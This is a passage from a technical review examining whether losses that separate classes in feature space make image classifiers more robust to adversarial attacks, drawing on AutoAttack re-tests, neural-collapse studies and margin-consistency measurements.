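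*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack that isn't adapted to a defence can overstate its robustness. The defence it tests gives each class a second, "dummy" output. The network answers "frog" if either the frog output or the dummy frog output is highest, and training steers attacked frogs towards the dummy. AutoAttack tries to push the frog score below some other score, and the dummy frog score is the easiest one to raise, so the label often stays correct. An attack that lowers both frog scores together cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%. Jun Zhu, who co-wrote both Max-Mahalanobis papers, also co-wrote this one.

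Adversarial training does not rule out masking either. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and weights on its penalty term. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also warn that many tests use unverified implementations of attacks or give competing attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations under equal conditions so evaluators can choose one that works.

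*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, uses single-step attacks and PGD instead of the stronger AutoAttack. It does so because AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Researchers can use weaker attacks to rank networks by how hard they are to fool with a given method, but not to support the claims of low adversarial risk made in the papers on separation losses.

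### Losses without an independent re-test

Pang and colleagues partly re-tested two older losses. Their ResNet-32 trained with Wen and colleagues' centre loss had 4.3% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD and at most 1% under the targeted version. With the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss, accuracy was 37.6% under ten steps of targeted PGD, 8.9% under 50 targeted steps and 4.9% under 50 untargeted steps. Pang and colleagues had an interest in low scores for competing methods, but their successful attacks still show that these networks were vulnerable. Agarwal and colleagues tested different networks, so their higher figures have not been directly re-tested.

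No one seems to have independently re-tested Ali and colleagues' Gaussian simplex loss, Mygdalis and Pitas's hyperspheres, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's latent point collapse, or Nakka and Salzmann's separation of bird and car features. Nakka and Salzmann observe that attacks make an image less similar to its own class's prototypes without moving it to those of another class. They attribute this to the large separation between prototypes, but an attack that stopped too early would produce the same pattern.

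The same gap exists for two methods from 2025 that combine separation with adversarial training. For each attacked image, Singh's method finds the nearest features from other classes and removes the part of the image's features that points towards them. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* reports that the features of attacked images stay close to the prototypes learned from unaltered images. Because both methods use adversarial training, a stronger attack is unlikely to reduce their accuracy to zero, but it could still shrink or eliminate the benefit of the added separation.

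Old code is one reason re-tests are rare. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied papers that proposed defences and had published code. After a few hours' work on each, they got the code from only 46 to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They also counted more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

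Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether language models could do this work unaided, given a paper and its code. The best system they tested in early 2025 succeeded 21% of the time on real research code. That figure is probably well out of date, and automated re-tests of the remaining losses may now be practical.

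## Experiments that add separation losses to adversarial or noise training

Adversarial training remained effective in the re-tests where separation losses failed, and researchers now often combine the two. The separation loss then has to improve a network that already withstands many attacks. In AutoAttack tests of networks with the same architecture, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was between 0.9 points lower and 3.4 points higher with a separation method than without one.

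### What adversarial training already separates

Adversarial training itself keeps confident predictions for different classes apart, as Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*. Suppose an attacker alters a frog picture so that the network gives it a 99% probability of being a cat. The frog probability is then at most 1%, so the cross-entropy loss is at least −log(0.01), or 4.6. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that an attack can cause. If that average is 0.5, at most 0.5/4.6 of the pictures, or 11%, can have such a confident error within the budget. For errors with a confidence of at least p, the limit is

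(average worst-case loss) / (−log(1 − p)).

The limit is much weaker for low-confidence errors. With the same average loss, up to 72% of pictures could have an altered copy for which the network assigns a wrong label a probability just above one half.

This result guarantees a region of input space around most frog pictures where the network never gives a confident wrong answer. To test it, Wu and colleagues took 300 random CIFAR-10 test pictures and searched within 0.03 of each for a picture that the network mislabeled with at least 90% confidence. They found such a picture near 277 of the 300 for an ordinary network, and near 26 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

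A second experiment in the same paper had a less favourable result. Wu and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts, and found confident errors at the same budget for 29.7% of the pictures that Mądry's network had originally labelled correctly, so the first search had probably missed many. Confidence was more useful at a budget of 0.01, where refusing to classify any picture below 95% confidence cut successful attacks from 11% to 1.1%, though it also rejected 17.5% of unaltered pictures.

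Adversarial training can bring classes closer together in the latent space. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) plotted the features of networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes of very unequal size. The classes were well separated after ordinary training but mixed after adversarial training. This overlap is the usual argument for adding a separation term to the loss.

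### Fixed centres

Pang and colleagues combined the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with adversarial training and compared the result with softmax cross-entropy on the same ResNet-32. They trained with two versions of ten-step PGD, one untargeted and one that aims at a chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

| Attack used in training | Loss | Unaltered | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
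| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | Softmax cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | Centre loss | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
| Targeted | Softmax cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | Centre loss | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |

With untargeted training, the centre loss added 1.1 points at the usual budget, but this gain has not been confirmed with AutoAttack. With targeted training it added 5.7 points, but that gain is even less believable. When the budget was doubled, the centre-loss network from targeted training lost only 8.4 points, while the softmax network trained the same way lost 31.8, which suggests gradient masking.

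### Pulling attacked features back to their class

A separation loss can also act on the features of attacked pictures. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, plotted these features and saw that attacks moved them away from their true class and in among those of another. Their method, triplet loss adversarial training, uses three pictures at a time: an attacked frog a, an unaltered frog p, and an unaltered picture n from another class. It adds the loss

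max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α),

where D is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and α is a margin. If the attacked frog has a distance of 0.3 from the other frog and 0.2 from a cat, and α is 0.05, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the cat is at least 0.05 further away than the frog. Lengthening the features doesn't change their angles, so the network cannot lower this loss by scaling everything up.

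Most pictures from other classes already lie far from the attacked frog and give a loss of zero, so Mao and colleagues choose the nearest one in the training batch. They compared this choice with a random one, and also tried using an unaltered picture as a and an attacked one as p. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Unaltered | One start | 20 starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
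| Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| With logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| With triplet loss, random other class | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| With triplet loss, roles switched | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| With triplet loss, nearest other class | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

Logit pairing pulls the scores of a picture and its attacked copy together without pushing other classes away. Both it and the triplet loss with random pictures seemed to help considerably under a single-start attack, but an attack with 20 starts reduced each gain to less than a point. Only the versions that pushed each picture away from its nearest competing picture kept a gain of about four or five points.

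This comparison nearly isolates the effect of separation, but choosing the picture from another class at random weakens the pull between the two frogs as well as the push away from the other class. When that picture is far enough away, the whole triplet loss is zero, including the part that pulls the frogs together.

Mao and colleagues measured a 4.8-point gain from their separation loss, and a later test with AutoAttack found a gain of 3.4 points. The result therefore held up fairly well, unlike most results for separation losses. On MNIST, they reported that accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 starts rose from 93.87% to 96.79%.

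*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) uses two loss terms. One, local compactness, is the average distance between the features of a picture and those of its attacked copies. Penalising this distance reduces how far an attack can move the features, which Mustafa and colleagues' loss did not limit. The penalty covers only the attacks that training finds, so a stronger attack might still move the features further.

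The global compactness loss sums the distances between pairs of pictures from the same class and subtracts 0.01 times the distances between pairs from different classes. In a batch with ten equally common classes, about nine pairs in ten come from different classes. Even so, enlarging all the features raises the loss unless pictures of different classes are, on average, more than 11 times as far apart as pictures of the same class. The loss mostly makes each class denser and only weakly pushes classes apart.

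Two further terms encourage confident predictions that stay the same under small changes, and are meant to keep the decision boundary in the gaps between clusters. Bui and colleagues report that adding the full method to Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training or to TRADES improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. They tested it with PGD (20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST), a weaker test than AutoAttack.

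### Classes of unequal size

Adversarial training works poorly on rare classes. Wang and colleagues kept 5,000 training images for each of five CIFAR-10 classes and 50 for each of the other five. Accuracy on unaltered images was about twice as high for the common classes as for the rare ones with ordinary training, and 16 times as high with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network misclassified every test image from three of the five rare classes.

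The standard remedy for class imbalance is to give images from the rare class more weight in the loss. In a test with cats and horses, a weight of 150 raised robust accuracy on the rare class from 0% to about 50%, but lowered it on the common class from 100% to about 50%. The trade-off was only slight with ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two Gaussian classes. In the simplest case, with a single feature, the common class has its centre at η and the rare class at −η, and both have a spread of σ. If the common class is K times as frequent and each rare example has a weight of ρ, the best boundary lies at

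(σ²/2η) · log(ρ/K).

With K = 100, σ = 1 and centres at 2 and −2, the unweighted boundary is at −1.15, well inside the rare class. It misclassifies 20% of the rare examples and 0.08% of the common ones. Setting ρ to 100 moves the boundary to zero and makes both error rates 2.3%. With centres at 4 and −4, the unweighted error on the rare class is only 0.03%, and reweighting barely raises the error on the common class.

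To separate the features of a real network, Wang and colleagues add a contrastive loss to adversarial training. For an attacked picture i with features zᵢ, the loss averages

−log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

over the other attacked pictures p of its class in the batch. The sum runs over all other pictures in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the features of pictures from the same class point in similar directions and those of other classes do not.

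The table compares reweighted adversarial training with and without this term on the dataset described above, using ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD at 8/255. Focal loss gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify, and LDAM enforces a larger margin for rare classes.

| Loss for predictions | Unaltered, without → with | Robust, without → with | Robust on rare classes, without → with |
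| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 53.4% → 59.1% | 28.3% → 30.0% | 3.4% → 11.7% |
| Focal loss | 52.8% → 62.9% | 27.8% → 28.4% | 3.2% → 15.9% |
| LDAM | 61.6% → 63.1% | 31.4% → 33.5% | 16.3% → 18.9% |

The test set has equal numbers of each class, so robust accuracy on the common classes can be calculated from these figures. It fell by about 11 points with focal loss, almost cancelling the gain on rare classes, and by about five with cross-entropy. Both groups improved only with LDAM. Across the four versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes that Wang and colleagues tried, the separation term raised overall robust accuracy by 0.4 to 5.1 points, and by at most 2.6 points with LDAM, the strongest of the three baselines. They did not use AutoAttack.

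### Separation as an angle

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) removes the effect of feature length by rescaling every feature vector and every row of the final layer's weights to length 1. The score of a class is then s·cos θ, where s is a fixed constant and θ is the angle between the feature vector and that class's weight vector. Training also requires the correct class's score to exceed the others by a set margin. Because every feature vector lies on the same sphere, the features can't be enlarged as in layout C, and classes can be separated only by widening the angles between them.

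The paper reports that this consistently improved several forms of adversarial training, including Mądry's method and TRADES, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) later added two terms that act directly on the angles, arguing that existing adversarial training methods did not use the angles.

*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) independently compared hypersphere embedding with plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and found a less consistent benefit. On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 points.

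### Shared prototypes

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues ran that comparison to test their own method, Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP). Each class has a prototype, a learned vector that serves as both the class's centre and its row of final-layer weights. Every prototype has a length of 40, and a class's score is the length of the feature vector's projection onto that class's prototype.

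The loss has four parts:

- **Classification** uses softmax cross-entropy on unaltered and attacked pictures.
- **Attraction** adds the squared distance from each picture's features to the prototype of its class, with a small weight.
- **Repulsion** pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. It subtracts the sum of the square roots of the differences between their coordinates, so the push is strongest where the two vectors are close together.
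- **Consistency** penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for a picture and its attacked copy, much as TRADES does.

Neither repulsion nor attraction rewards enlarging the features without limit. The prototypes have a fixed length, and attraction penalises features that move beyond them.

In Adv-DPNP, attacked images train the layers that compute features, but only clean images update the class prototypes. An attacked frog's features may lie among those of cats, so averaging them into the frog prototype would pull it towards the wrong class. However, the published update rule for the prototypes also includes the consistency term, which depends on both the clean and attacked versions of each image.

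The table gives results for ResNet-18 at 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on pictures the network misclassifies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 52.75% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 50.77% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
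| TRADES | 81.38% | 53.18% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 51.94% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 53.68% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP's accuracy is 1.0 point higher than that of plain adversarial training and 0.18 points higher than that of TRADES, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, hypersphere embedding and MART are both slightly more robust than Adv-DPNP. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so such small differences may be due to chance. Adv-DPNP gains more on unaltered images, where it beats TRADES by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100.

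The added terms show no sign of masking gradients. AutoAttack lowered Adv-DPNP's accuracy by 4.5 points more than 20-step PGD did, and the gap was 4.6 points for plain adversarial training. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 500 lowered Adv-DPNP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.9 points, and attacking the full training loss instead of cross-entropy made almost no difference.

The method separated the classes. The two closest Adv-DPNP prototypes were 94.5 degrees apart, near the 96.4 degrees between every pair of centres in a simplex arrangement of ten classes. With plain adversarial training, the two closest weight vectors were only 64.9 degrees apart. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also divided the distance from each class centre to the nearest other centre by the average distance of the class's pictures from their own centre. For attacked pictures, this ratio rose from 0.61 with plain adversarial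 training to 1.62 with Adv-DPNP, while robust accuracy rose by only one point.

The ratio somewhat favours Adv-DPNP, because it uses weight vectors as class centres for the other networks, whose features don't necessarily cluster around those vectors. A measure based on each class's actual average avoids this problem. It divides the variance within each class by the variance between classes, so lower values mean better separation. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.059 for Adv-DPNP, 0.082 for plain adversarial training and 0.156 for TRADES. TRADES had the worst separation of the five robust networks but the second-best accuracy under AutoAttack.

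We can't attribute even the one-point gain to separation, because Adv-DPNP also adds the consistency term and trains on unaltered pictures, and the paper has no experiment that removes only repulsion. Adv-DPNP's largest robustness gain came under an attack not used in training, 100-step PGD in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 55.1%, compared with 51.0% for plain adversarial training. On pictures with blur, noise and other common corruptions, the gain was 0.6 points.

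### Separation with Gaussian noise

Adversarial training is slow because it has to attack every picture, whereas adding random noise takes almost no computation. But withstanding noise is much easier than withstanding an attacker. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 changes a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, seven times the usual attack budget of 0.5, but typically moves it only 0.06 along the direction straight to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and 0.2 away, the picture keeps its label under this noise more than 99.9% of the time, yet an attacker can change the label with less than half the usual budget.

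Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, combined noise with a separation loss. Let m be the average of a class's features, calculated from unaltered pictures only. Alongside softmax cross-entropy, their loss has three main terms:

- **Compactness** penalises a picture's features if they are more than 0.5 from m.
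- **Margin** penalises the class if m is less than 5 from the nearest decision boundary.
- **Noise alignment** penalises the features of a noisy picture if they are more than 0.5 from m.

When the compactness and margin terms reach zero, any two training images of the same class are at most 1 apart in latent space, and any two from different classes are at least 9 apart. Every training image then has a latent margin of at least 4.5.

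Nguyen and colleagues also proved that the loss needs both a compactness term and a margin term. Multiplying the weights and constants of the layer that produces the features, along with the constants b of the final layer, by ν also multiplies the features, the latent margins and the spread of each class by ν, without changing any label. Enlarging the features could therefore satisfy a margin term alone, and shrinking them could satisfy a compactness term alone. When the loss has both terms, either change makes one of them worse. Using both closes the loophole of layout C but still doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant.

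The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18. The networks that trained with noise all used a spread of 0.06, or about 15/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise 8/255 | Noise 16/255 | Noise 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 87.7% | 64.9% | 50.3% |
| Noisy pictures only | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Unaltered and noisy pictures | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
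| Stability training | 91.1% | 91.3% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| Separation loss with noise | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 89.4% |

Stability training pulls the features of each noisy picture towards those of its unaltered copy. At a noise level of 16/255, the full method gains 26 points over ordinary training, but training on both unaltered and noisy pictures alone gains 25. The added terms contribute about one point at that noise level and about one point on unaltered pictures. On SVHN, they add just under one point in both cases.

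The separation losses helped more against changes absent from training. On a set of 1,897 road photographs, training with these losses gave 94.1% accuracy when random patches were covered, compared with 87.9% for training on unaltered and noisy photographs and 89.9% for ordinary training. The test set had only about 380 photographs.

An ablation compared the compactness term with the margin term, which separates the classes, without using noisy images in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.3% with the margin term alone, 93.4% with the compactness term alone and 94.0% with both. The order was the same on SVHN. The results don't include accuracy under noise, so they cannot show which term makes the network more robust.

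Nguyen and colleagues did not test any adversarial attack. Gains against noise are no substitute, since the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss also helped against noise but failed completely against AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues did prove that keeping features stable under noise limits the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the picture changes. For noise with a spread of σ that never moves the features by more than δ, the squared curvatures in all directions add up to at most

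8w²δ²/σ⁴,

where w is the length of the longest row of the final layer's weights. With w = 1, δ = 1 and σ = 0.06, the limit is about 617,000. This allows a curvature of 786 in a single direction, enough for an attack with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 to raise the loss by about 98. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues measured lower curvature with their method than with ordinary training, but the theorem is far too loose to rule out adversarial examples.

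## Measurements of separation and robustness in trained networks

Ordinary training with softmax cross-entropy also separates the classes and packs each one tightly if it continues for long enough. Researchers can therefore measure existing networks trained without a special loss and check whether those with well-separated, dense classes are hard to attack.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the features late in training. They trained three standard types of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks labelled almost every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the correct class can still increase its lead. They observed four changes, which they called neural collapse:

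- The features of each class shrink towards their average, until the spread within classes is negligible compared with the distance between them.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all features, approach the simplex arrangement.
- Each class's row of weights in the final layer comes to point in the same direction as its class average.
- The network's label becomes the class with the nearest average.

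Ordinary training thus approaches the geometry that Pang and colleagues imposed with their centre loss. However, a simplex fits only if the number of classes exceeds the number of features by at most one. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) describes the shapes that appear when there are more classes than that.

Papyan and colleagues expected collapse to make networks more robust. When the final layer's weights form a simplex, the layer amplifies changes equally in every direction that separates the classes, so none is unusually sensitive. But this argument covers only the final layer, and the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

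A test of this prediction ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each of 21 combinations of network and dataset, at the first epoch without training errors and at the last epoch. Between those epochs, the change needed to alter a label grew by a median of 0.025 times the length of the image's pixel vector. The mean increase was 0.245, almost ten times the median, so a few networks account for most of it. DeepFool may also have overestimated the necessary change, as it did for latent point collapse.

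Most proofs that neural collapse should occur treat the features as free variables that training can place anywhere. These proofs leave out the input images, so they can't be used to predict what happens when an attacker changes one. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) drops the assumption that features are free variables and proves that training can collapse each class for certain well-separated data.

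### Where attacked pictures land

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked the training images, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The features of these images had collapsed almost completely, yet the attack reduced accuracy to zero. High relative separation and high density together are therefore not enough for robustness.

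Su and colleagues' attack worked on training images. If they had attacked only test images, incomplete collapse could have explained the result, because *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 had collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images.

Random noise hardly disturbed the collapse. Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value, which changes a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The attack can change a picture by at most the same distance, so its greater effect on the collapse comes from the direction of the change.

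When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked pictures by their true class, they found neither compact classes nor a simplex. When they grouped them by the label the network now gave them, the average of each group lay in nearly the same direction as the original centre of that class. An attacked picture of a frog that the network labels a cat tends to land near the cat centre, well beyond the boundary, which they call "cluster leaping". The attack only tried to raise the loss for the correct label, so it could have pushed the features far from every class.

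In a second experiment, they attacked the examples in each class to make the network assign them to the next class in a fixed order, and every attack succeeded. The features of the attacked examples again formed groups at nearly equal angles to one another, but these groups were less compact than the original classes and their mean vectors had unequal lengths.

If the class centres were 14.9 apart, as in Pang and colleagues' losses, an attack could move a frog picture's features to the cat centre only if the network stretched the pixel change by a factor of at least 8.6. This factor is twice the Lipschitz limit of 4.3 for protecting a picture at its class centre.

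### The geometry after adversarial training

Su and colleagues also trained networks adversarially until they labelled every training picture correctly, with and without an attack. Neural collapse occurred in these networks too. The unaltered pictures formed one simplex and the attacked pictures another, and the two coincided by the end of training. The attacked pictures were more spread out around the shared centres than the unaltered ones. Labelling each picture by its nearest centre was also robust to the attacks on the network.

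On test images, accuracy under attack was below 40%, and the features of the attacked images did not form a simplex. Adversarial training had aligned the two sets of features only for the training images. This matches the large gap between training and test robustness that Yang and colleagues measured.

TRADES produced a different geometry. Su and colleagues drove both parts of the TRADES loss close to zero, but the spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, stayed about ten times as large as with adversarial training, and the class centres did not approach a simplex. Since TRADES produces robust networks, robustness does not require collapse. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' measurements of TRADES also support this conclusion.

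Su and colleagues also used an early layer of ordinary networks to label each attacked picture by the nearest class centre, and about 40% of these labels were correct. However, the attacks had targeted the full network. An attacker who knew that the early layer decided the label would target that layer, so the 40% does not measure the early layer's robust accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about which arrangement of features is best. *3D-ANC* (2025) tries to make classifiers of 3D point clouds more robust by setting equal angles between class centres. *CCAR* (2026) argues against the simplex because it spreads each class's information across all the features. It proposes a block-diagonal arrangement instead, in which the features outside a class's block stay near zero and can absorb an attacker's changes. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses collapse to guide training, cites Su and colleagues' results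 as a reason to test robustness separately from the compactness of unaltered features.

### How far an attack moves the features

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far attacks moved the features of 48 small networks trained on MNIST. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. For each network, they divided the average distance that an attack moved the features by the median distance between the features of two unaltered pictures. Enlarging all the features, as layout C does, does not change this ratio.

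They report that accuracy and feature movement can rank networks in opposite orders. When each network faced the kind of attack used in its own training, the networks trained on the attack they call ℓ∞ lost the least accuracy. But at the three largest budgets, these networks' features moved further than those of the other two adversarially trained groups.

But the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was stronger than the paper's ℓ∞ attack. FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, while the ℓ∞ attack moves only the most sensitive value that far and the others by less. At the same ε, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by 23.2 points and the ℓ∞ attack reduced it by only 5.5. The next table compares three kinds of network under FGSM at the largest budget.

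| Training | Accuracy lost, in points | Relative movement of features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Both measures give the same order under the same attack, so the reversal probably came from the unequal tests. The measures are still not proportional. Training on the ℓ∞ attack achieved 55% of FGSM training's reduction in movement, but only 25% of its reduction in lost accuracy. Features can move less and still cross a boundary. Ismalej and colleagues calculated these distances in a three-dimensional embedding of the features, which may distort them.

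### Margin consistency

Another test is whether the pictures nearest a boundary in latent space are also the easiest to attack. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if ranking pictures by latent margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin.

They approximated the latent margin with the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores. The logit margin is proportional to the latent margin if the final layer's weight vectors are all equally far apart. Using the exact latent margin instead changed the results very little. To estimate the input margin, they ran FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, with no limit on the size of the change to the input. FAB can overestimate the true margin, but the robust accuracy calculated from its estimates differed from AutoAttack's by only 1.3 points on average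 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation τ. Taking every possible pair of pictures,

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share in opposite orders).

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the same picture is closer to the boundary by both margins in 87.5% of pairs.

| Networks | Number | Kendall correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, apart from two exceptions | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
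| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, the two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The score gap therefore helps identify vulnerable pictures with little computation. For the 30 consistent ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a threshold that flags 95% of the pictures with an input margin below 8/255 also flags 12% to 33% of the safe ones. For the two exceptions, such a threshold flags about 83% of the safe ones. Ngnawé and colleagues could also estimate a consistent network's robust accuracy on all 10,000 test pictures by attacking only 500 of them.

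Both exceptions came from methods that try to increase the input margin directly, one by Ding and colleagues and the other by Xu and colleagues. Xu's network had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, the third highest of the 19 on CIFAR-10, so a network can be robust without being margin-consistent. One CIFAR-100 network was margin-consistent but not robust, with a correlation of 0.83 and a robust accuracy of only 19%.

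The features of the two exceptions still contained information about the input margin. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the margin from these features, the correlations rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency. Suppose the gap between the top two scores can change by at most 50 times the size of a pixel change. One picture could have an input margin of 0.02 and a score gap of 1, while another has an input margin of 0.04 and a score gap of 0.5. Both satisfy the limit, but the picture with the larger score gap is easier to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the network stretches distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every picture.

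Complete neural collapse would make the score gap useless for identifying vulnerable pictures, because every picture in a class would have the same features and the same gap. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks never collapse completely, and that the remaining differences within a class contain the information about the input margin. A loss that packs each class more tightly could therefore make vulnerable pictures harder to identify.

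The score gap is also a poor way to detect pictures that an attacker has already altered. FAB stops close to the boundary, where the gap is tiny, but an attacker can move a picture further into the wrong class. The leaps that Su and colleagues observed in ordinary networks end near the centre of the wrong class, where the gap is large.

### Comparing one network with another

Margin consistency compares images within one network, so it does not imply that a network with larger latent margins is more robust than another.

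| Network | Latent margins of three pictures | Stretch towards the boundary | Input margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
| B | 5, 10, 15 | 100 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 |

Both networks are perfectly margin-consistent. B has five times the latent margins but only half the input margins.

Real networks differ in the same way. Ngnawé and colleagues had to set the score-gap threshold at 11.04 to catch 95% of vulnerable images in a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, but at only 1.20 in another robust ResNet-18. An image with a gap of 5 would therefore be flagged as vulnerable in the first network but not in the second.

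Some studies find a correlation between class separation and robustness across networks. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models by the Structure of the Learned Feature-Space* (2021) used k-means, which groups features without using their labels, and checked how well the groups matched the true classes. At the two mildest levels of image corruption, match quality had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the networks' robustness. These corruptions, such as changes in brightness, are not chosen to be the worst case for the network, as an attacker's changes are.

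*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested on a large scale whether margins and similar measures predict the gap between robustness on training and test images. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites it for the finding that margin measures often have a strong negative correlation with this gap, and infers that margins above some threshold may harm robustness on new images. A negative correlation would more naturally mean that larger margins go with a smaller gap. Either way, a small gap need not mean high robustness, since a network that withstands attacks on 45% of both training and test images has no gap.

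Correlations like these also don't show that separation causes robustness, because networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these could affect both. More training data, for example, could improve both even if separation had no effect on robustness. Isolating the effect of separation requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Training with fixed-centre losses came closer to this than any comparison of existing networks, and the network trained with the centre loss showed no robustness to AutoAttack.

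### Cats, dogs and trucks

Robustness also varies widely between the classes of a single network. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured the largest difference in robust accuracy between two classes after adversarial training. It was 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs, and up to 80 points on ImageNet. (For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the comparison used 12 random classes.)

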